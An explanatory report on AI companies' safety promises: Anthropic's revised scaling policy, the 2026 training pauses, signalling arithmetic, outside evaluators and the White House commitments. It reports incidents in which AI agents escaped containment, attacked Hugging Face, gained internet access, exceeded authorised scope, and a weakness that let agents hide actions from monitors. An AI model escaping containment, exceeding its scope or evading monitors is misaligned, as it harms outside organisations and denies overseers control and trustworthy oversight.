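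In return, the company promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it used only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it would grade itself, though it called them "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers one of the most capable models and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version.

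### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on every developer. If it paused while careless companies carried on, it said, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

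The thresholds had also been harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure itself. Anthropic also said that no company could achieve the strongest security alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

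Another argument, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy discouraged candour. If admitting that a model was dangerous would trigger a pause, the company had a reason not to admit it. This is a real problem, but an outside examiner could have reduced it without removing the pause.

The revision came in the same week as a deadline from the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its models. That dispute was about how customers could use the models, not when the company would stop training them, and the timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other.

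Critics mostly accused Anthropic of having misled people about how firm the promise was. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the revision, accepted some of this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the policy had always been open to change, but that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

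In the discussion of that post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. His own writing, which discussed escape clauses, supports him on this point. Anthropic's public statements were less guarded. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming British proposals for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy and said that the company was adopting it "unilaterally".

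In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treated the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund were more favourable after initial misgivings. They thought it better for the company to admit that it would not pause than to leave in place a promise it would break, or to use the exception and argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. But they warned that deploying a model with a published account of its risks would attract much less attention than breaking a promise to pause. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

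### When a promise is credible

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still find it worthwhile to keep when keeping it becomes expensive. In the simplest version, a company keeps its promise as long as

L + R + S > G,

where L is the expected legal penalty for breaking it, R is the damage to the company's reputation, S is the cost of losing staff who cared about it, and G is the gain from breaking it. For a promise to pause, G is mostly the business that the company would lose by pausing.

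Suppose a company would have to pause for six months, during which half of its sales would go to competitors. Breaking the promise would cost it $2 billion in penalties, reputation and staff. If it sells $100 million a month, pausing costs

6 × 0.5 × $0.1 billion = $0.3 billion,

and the company pauses. If its sales later grow to $1 billion a month, pausing costs $3 billion, so it breaks the promise. The managers may be just as sincere as before. With these invented figures the promise fails once sales exceed about $670 million a month, unless the cost of breaking it grows too.

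Competition matters because customers with no alternative will wait. If only a tenth of sales went elsewhere, the larger company would lose $0.6 billion by pausing and would keep its promise. Difficult safeguards make the problem worse because they take longer to build, which lengthens the pause. A company might therefore keep its promise at level 3 but break it at level 4.

A company that sincerely cares about safety may still break a promise to pause. The harm an unsafe model might do gives it a reason to pause, but if it believes that pausing would hand the lead to a more careless developer, it will also see safety as a reason to break its word. Anthropic made this argument. It may be right, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

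The right to revise weakens a promise further, because a company that changes its policy in advance and explains why will usually suffer less damage to its reputation than one that openly breaks it. Anthropic revised its policy before it reached the levels at which it expected compliance to become impossible. The promise would have been more credible if an outside body could have vetoed the change, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust only had a right to be consulted. A later revision, described on Anthropic's policy page, allowed the trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust more influence over what the public learns, but not a veto over whether the company pauses.

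### Whether the promise was symbolic

People who predicted in 2023 that Anthropic would rewrite the promise when it became inconvenient were right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said after the revision that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong asked where he had said so beforehand. The question was reasonable because a dated prediction is much better evidence of foresight than a claim made afterwards.

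But "empty" is too strong for the policy as a whole. The classifiers and extra security were changes in conduct, and the promise to pause may have helped to produce them. If staff believe that a launch cannot go ahead without safeguards, they have a reason to finish the safeguards in time, which makes a pause unnecessary. Counting pauses would miss this effect.

The best reading of the record is that the policy influenced Anthropic while compliance was manageable, and that the company withdrew the promise to pause before keeping it became very burdensome. This resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members seem to have done what was cheap and in their interest. It is a poor result for anyone who wanted protection against the most dangerous models, because safeguards for those models are the hardest to build. Because Anthropic changed the policy first, nobody can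 know whether it would have paused under the old wording, though Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely.

A company that withdraws a promise to pause can still pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety work could keep up.

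Anthropic reports some early success with the replacement goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that would find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. The company reported completing this in October 2026, almost three months early. That is better evidence than a signature because the goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison. But Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and was moderately confident of success when it began, so this is weak evidence of what it will do when a goal conflicts with a launch.

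### Promises at other companies

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The promise did not cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that it had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had published no accounts that outsiders could use to check. The team did publish research, so the promise may have changed something, but OpenAI appears not to have delivered the computing power it promised.

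In February 2026, a dispute arose over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to apply the framework's safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish.

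OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. The rule is sensible because a model that cannot act alone for long has less opportunity to cause this kind of harm. But OpenAI offered the clarification when it released the model, and it is hard to hold a company to its own rules if it can decide what they mean at that point. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar weakness, since it let the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy decide how to resolve unintentional ambiguities.

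Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a published promise can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small beside the likely cost of a long pause. Developers can also change their plans as long as they publish the new version and a justification, so ignoring a promise is legally riskier than withdrawing it.

Sixteen companies made a broader promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks by March 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the original sixteen had not produced one that they counted. The promise to publish probably led some companies to produce frameworks sooner, since it had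 a deadline and anyone could see who had missed it.

The promise to stop is harder to check. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Its 2026 policy is difficult to reconcile with them because it lets the company continue when it considers the risks high but thinks the benefits justify them.

The Future of Life Institute compares companies' safety work in its AI Safety Index, which it updated in July 2026. The institute gathers evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and a panel of outside experts awards letter grades in several areas. The highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+. The institute is also an advocate. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and it chooses the questions on which the experts grade companies. An organisation with different aims might ask different questions, but the grades shouldn't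 be dismissed for that reason, because the evidence is open to inspection. Much of that evidence is what companies publish about themselves, so a company can improve its grade partly by writing a better policy.

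## The AI slowdowns of 2026 and the question of motive

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. But by the end of the year it had postponed its next model, and OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models. Executives at both companies were saying the whole industry should slow down. Critics doubted that they meant it and directed most of their suspicion at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

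### The calls from June to September

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems. If the trend continued, AI might become able to design its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement), and people might lose control of those successors. Favaro and Clark thought the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development.

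They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and could prove it. They did not offer to pause alone, arguing that this would only change who was in front. They admitted that proof would be hard to obtain, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that cheated could take the lead. An agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

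In July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By early September senior people at OpenAI were making similar arguments. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards.

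On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further than his colleagues had in June, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

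Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

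Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

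### What stopped and what carried on

The pauses followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and, in the worst cases, broke into other organisations' computers. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
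| OpenAI | Use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with runs restarting one by one |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
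| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | The first training stage of its next model | From November to January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | From November |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had slowed down over the summer because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability the company classed as critical. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI told readers of its policy newsletter that this was not a pause on all research, training or products.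 The company later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. Anthropic described its own summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published three days after that.

OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed once it had tested its defences, fixed the flaws it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI itself set these conditions and judged when it had met them.

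The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra affected a product rather than research. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Amodei said that no actual or suspected security incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay, and it had released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

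### The charges against Anthropic

The June essay appeared as Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, prepared for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Nolan (2026) reported the two facts together in the Fortune article *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, and many critics connected them.

*Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*, in The Executive Brief, includes several of their comments, which Business Insider first reported. Gary Marcus called the proposal rhetoric that required no sacrifice and "perfectly timed for the IPO". He thought Anthropic wanted both to talk about a pause and to use less cautious rivals as a reason to rush ahead. Francesco Bianchi, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, found it convenient that a market leader wanted to freeze the status quo.

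Others suspected a plan to shut out competitors. The economist Luis Garicano said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the profits of companies that charge for access. He argued that if those companies frightened governments enough, only "trusted developers" might be allowed to operate. Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld, predicted that Anthropic would use its reputation for caution to obtain favourable rules, perhaps including limits on open-source rivals and on chip exports to China. Jen Zhu Scott, another technology executive, said instead that Anthropic was running out of computing power and energy.

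An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was not calling for a pause, only for systems that would make one possible. This corrected some of the headlines but did not answer Marcus's complaint that Anthropic didn't really want a pause. Amodei replied more directly in September, writing that Anthropic had long warned about AI and supported regulation, even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

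The critics relied mostly on incentives and timing. The incentives were real, but the timing was weak evidence. Anthropic spent at least half a year preparing to go public, so anything it said about safety between June and November would have come at a convenient moment. Amodei had also been working on AI risks since 2016, before Anthropic existed.

Later conduct is more useful evidence, since the suggested motives lead to different predictions about it. If Anthropic had wanted only to impress buyers of its shares, its interest in restraint should have faded after the listing on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced new restrictions and asked Congress for stricter ones. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because a listed company still has a share price to protect.

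Gibbs's prediction did better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's September plan included restrictions on advanced chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Both would hamper Anthropic's competitors. But Amodei had argued publicly for chip controls since at least January 2025, so his support for them is weak evidence of a new scheme.

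His position on regulation is harder to interpret. In the second essay, he opposed both a federal law that would generally stop states from going further and any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. A company seeking lenient rules would favor both. But by Wiblin's account, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have blocked several kinds of state safety law. When Congress considers a specific bill, the clauses that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence than either essay.

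### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such statements can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. For example, a passenger has no reason to lie to a taxi driver about where he wants to go. A company that asks the public to trust it is in a different position, because a careless company would benefit from that trust as much as a careful one.

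Costly signals are harder to fake. The standard example comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, an employer can infer from it that someone is able, provided that able people find it easier to earn one. If everyone found a degree equally hard to earn, an employer would learn nothing about ability from it, however expensive it was.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose that observers think one company in four is sincere about safety, so that the odds of sincerity are 1 to 3. When a company does something, they should update the odds as follows:

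new odds = old odds × (share of sincere companies that would do it ÷ share of insincere companies that would do it).

If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish a statement in favour of slowing down, the odds that a company which publishes one is sincere rise from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.375. That raises the probability from 25% to only about 27%. If 60% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would pause training, a pause raises the odds from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.6/0.1 = 2, a probability of about 67%.

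Both results depend on the gap between the two shares, and circumstances can close that gap. After a public security failure, almost any company would stop to make repairs. An insincere company may also want to pause if investors admire pauses.

| Act | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in favour of slowing down | 90% | 80% | 27% |
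| Pause that the company chose freely | 60% | 10% | 67% |
| Pause after a public security failure | 95% | 85% | 27% |
| Pause that investors are likely to admire | 60% | 40% | 33% |

A company's failure to pause is also evidence about its sincerity. Under the figures for a freely chosen pause, 40% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would carry on, so an observer who sees a company carry on should lower the probability that it is sincere from 25% to about 13%.

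### Judging the real acts

The June essay committed Anthropic to little. It promised some research on verification, which takes money and effort, but Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Musk's three words committed him to even less. Repeating a statement adds little evidence of sincerity, since a company willing to publish one insincere essay would probably publish another.

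OpenAI's pauses in July and September were mostly forced. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to find out how they escaped, if only for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI's steps beyond the immediate repairs are better evidence of its motives. It held back its largest training run while smaller ones went ahead, and it estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The monitoring will become stronger evidence the longer it lasts, because an insincere company would be tempted to cut it once the public lost interest.

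OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was somewhere between forced and voluntary. OpenAI acted on its own tests, before the model could harm any customers. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company that cared about safety only to limit its legal bills might have held it back too.

The postponement of Anthropic's next model is the best candidate for a freely chosen pause. The main evidence that it happened is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches found that the prospectus already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks of buying the shares. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this hostile critic accepted that the company had delayed something.

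It is less clear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its new products arrived on schedule before the listing, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the postponement made headlines. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds were about to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise does not show that investors approved. If Scott was right about the shortage of computing power, delaying a large training run might even have helped Anthropic by leaving more capacity for paying customers. An insincere company might therefore have done the same, which is a reason to place the delay nearer 33% than 67%. Withholding newer models from general release is stronger evidence of sincerity, since those models could have been earning money.

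The restraint that set Anthropic back the most may have come before any of the essays. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. That is his own estimate, and Anthropic also had selfish reasons for caution. The model had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks of its first limited use, and criminals with the same tool could have caused a scandal that damaged Anthropic as well as its victims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly summarizes the record by saying that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term setback to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

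### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions by checking the companies' claims about themselves. Anthropic began letting evaluators in about a month after Amodei's promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work with access similar to an employee's.

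CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

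Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who may publish without approval but have less access than METR.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic's concession on this point makes the arrangement more credible. An insincere company has more to lose than a sincere one from an inspector who can publish bad news, so admitting an inspector is a better signal than promising to. The signal is weakened because Anthropic chose the inspector and had already signed the White House accord, which asked for outside auditors.

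Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected security specialists' reactions to the move. John Strand, who owns a security-testing company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Six people with an employee's access will also have as many documents to review as an employee can open, and will have to leave many unread.

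The terms let METR inspect and publish, but not stop a training run. Publication still addresses one of the main complaints about Anthropic's delay, that nobody outside the company can tell whether it took place. METR's staff could look for the original November schedule in the company's records and see when training starts in January. If they report on both, the public will no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word.

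METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and published the results on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

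### Sincere pauses and useful pauses

OpenAI's September pause was poor evidence of sincerity, but it probably made the company's systems safer. During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they had found before it resumed training. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so people with no connection to the company benefited. Dismissing these repairs because OpenAI may have acted from fear of another scandal would be the genetic fallacy.

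Anthropic says that its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay. Still, the claim is about work done in the time gained, which is what Amodei had said would matter.

A pause can also be sincere but too small. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. He proposed that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days and described Anthropic's shorter one as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's wait to driving through thick fog near the Grand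 Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. His objection is to the size of the step and would apply however good Anthropic's motives were.

The step is smaller than 14 days suggests, because researchers do not stop work during the wait. They carry on with the previous model. Suppose that a new model would make their research 10% faster. The work they do in 14 days with the old model would have taken

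14 ÷ 1.1 = 12.7 days

with the new one, so the rule delays them by only 1.3 days. On the same assumption, even a 90-day wait would delay them by about eight days. If the new model doubled their speed, the 14-day rule would cost them seven days. The rule therefore matters most in the situation Amodei fears, when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. Even then it can never add more than 14 days per model. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level of capability that worries him. Six waits would add at most 84 days.

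Longer pauses have other problems. In the August forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that even a well-meant pause would probably fail. Anyone who secretly kept training would gain a great deal, because AI is useful to its owner even when hidden, while weapons are most useful as a threat that others know about. Antra also expects that politics would make a pause almost impossible to end, and that companies and governments would foresee this and prepare to evade the pause. On this view, no ban on training new models would hold for more than three or four years.

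These arguments apply mainly to long pauses imposed by law. Six weeks is too short for a hidden industry to develop, and one company's delay imposes no rule for its rivals to evade. The arguments apply more to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, because that depends on many companies slowing down together and on each being able to see that the others have.

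## Company promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Most of the slowdowns of 2026 were decisions that one company made about its own work. AI companies have also twice made joint promises to an American president. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments from the Biden administration. In September 2026, six signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Researchers have compared the 2023 promises with what the companies did, which gives some idea of what to expect from the accord.

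### The eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Two commitments concerned product safety. Companies would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. Two more concerned security. They would guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four concerned public trust. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

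The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover a company whose new models stayed slightly behind the leading ones. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

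Academic experts told Tech Brew (2023) that the agreements fell far short, and one complained that the United States still relied on voluntary measures while the European Union prepared to legislate. This was a fair criticism of the lack of enforcement, but it didn't show whether the companies would keep their promises anyway.

### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they looked for evidence in the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each pair separately and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

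The seventh commitment, on social risks, shows how the scoring worked. It includes "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", and each of these phrases became an indicator. To pass the indicator on empowering teams, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI had the highest overall score but failed this indicator. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both made the team's assessment part of preparing a model for launch and let the team block malicious users.

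The indicator on children was easier to satisfy. Meta passed because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues knew about the contradiction but gave credit for any constructive step, since the commitment doesn't define what protecting children requires. A "yes" on an indicator like this means only that the company took some constructive step.

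The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The averages for individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for securing weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two of the three indicators each. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it describes add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

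The gap between 92% and 17% exaggerates the difference in effort because the scoring counted some irrelevant promises as kept and others as broken. Eight companies made no sound or image models but received full credit for marking such content. Without those 32 points, the overall average would be about 50%. Companies that mostly do not develop models scored zero for guarding weights, although Wang and colleagues accept that this commitment did not suit them.

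On information sharing, all sixteen companies received the point for taking part in a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. But only seven could show that a forum they had joined passed on information about risks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that gave the government non-public information.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. That would be a selection effect, like the one among the electric utilities that joined Climate Challenge early. Inflection's result supports this explanation. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and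 averaged 74%. Inflection did not belong, and it scored 37%, below the September average. This is only one company, and Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, but the result suggests that signing early mattered less than being a leading developer.

### What the scores cannot show

A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a security team has good reasons not to describe its defences. The 17% score for weights is therefore good evidence that the public could not tell whether companies guarded their weights, but weak evidence that companies left them unguarded. The 34% score for rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it.

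The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. One of the searches covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", half a year before any of them signed. OpenAI had described outside experts' red-teaming of GPT-4 that March, so the promise it made in July cannot be why it began red-teaming. Every company received the point for reporting its models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies like to advertise what their products can do.

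The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024 are a more plausible effect of the 2023 White House commitments, because the institute did not exist when the two companies signed those commitments. But President Biden's executive order and the example of Britain's institute may have mattered as much.

A better study would score the same companies on the same indicators as of June 2023 and add developers that never signed, such as xAI and the French company Mistral. Selection effects would still be a problem, but the study would at least separate what companies started doing from what they already did. Under the current scoring, a company could get 100% on a purely symbolic commitment, or zero on one that had led it to spend heavily on secret defences.

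Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each commitment should have a precise goal and specify what evidence would show that a company has reached it. It should also fit the company's role, so that a business that mostly uses other companies' models does not promise to protect weights it doesn't have. Finally, the public should be able to check whether companies have kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies publish a report listing what they did for each commitment and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken. A company's own account of what it would have done anyway would be open to doubt, but most companies currently do not give one.

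### The text of the 2026 accord

All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had also signed in 2023. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure the models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the outside auditor should check that these controls work, and the board committee should receive their reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

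The clause on hacking is unusually demanding. Most of the accord describes activities, but this clause calls for a result, which is that a model does not break into other people's systems. The companies signed the accord about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A single attack like that would breach the clause if it were binding.

However, the accord introduces it with the weak words "we believe each company should". It also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. That is firmer than "should", so the statement that the companies "will" meet on standards is not quite the accord's only promise. But the phrase is still loose, because a company can be committed to doing something without owing anyone anything in particular.

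The accord set no deadline or penalty and did not require companies to publish anything. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that it names no federal agency to supervise compliance, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it prescribes no common auditor or testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company chooses to monitor only for the crudest hacking attempts, an auditor could truthfully report that its controls are operating as intended.

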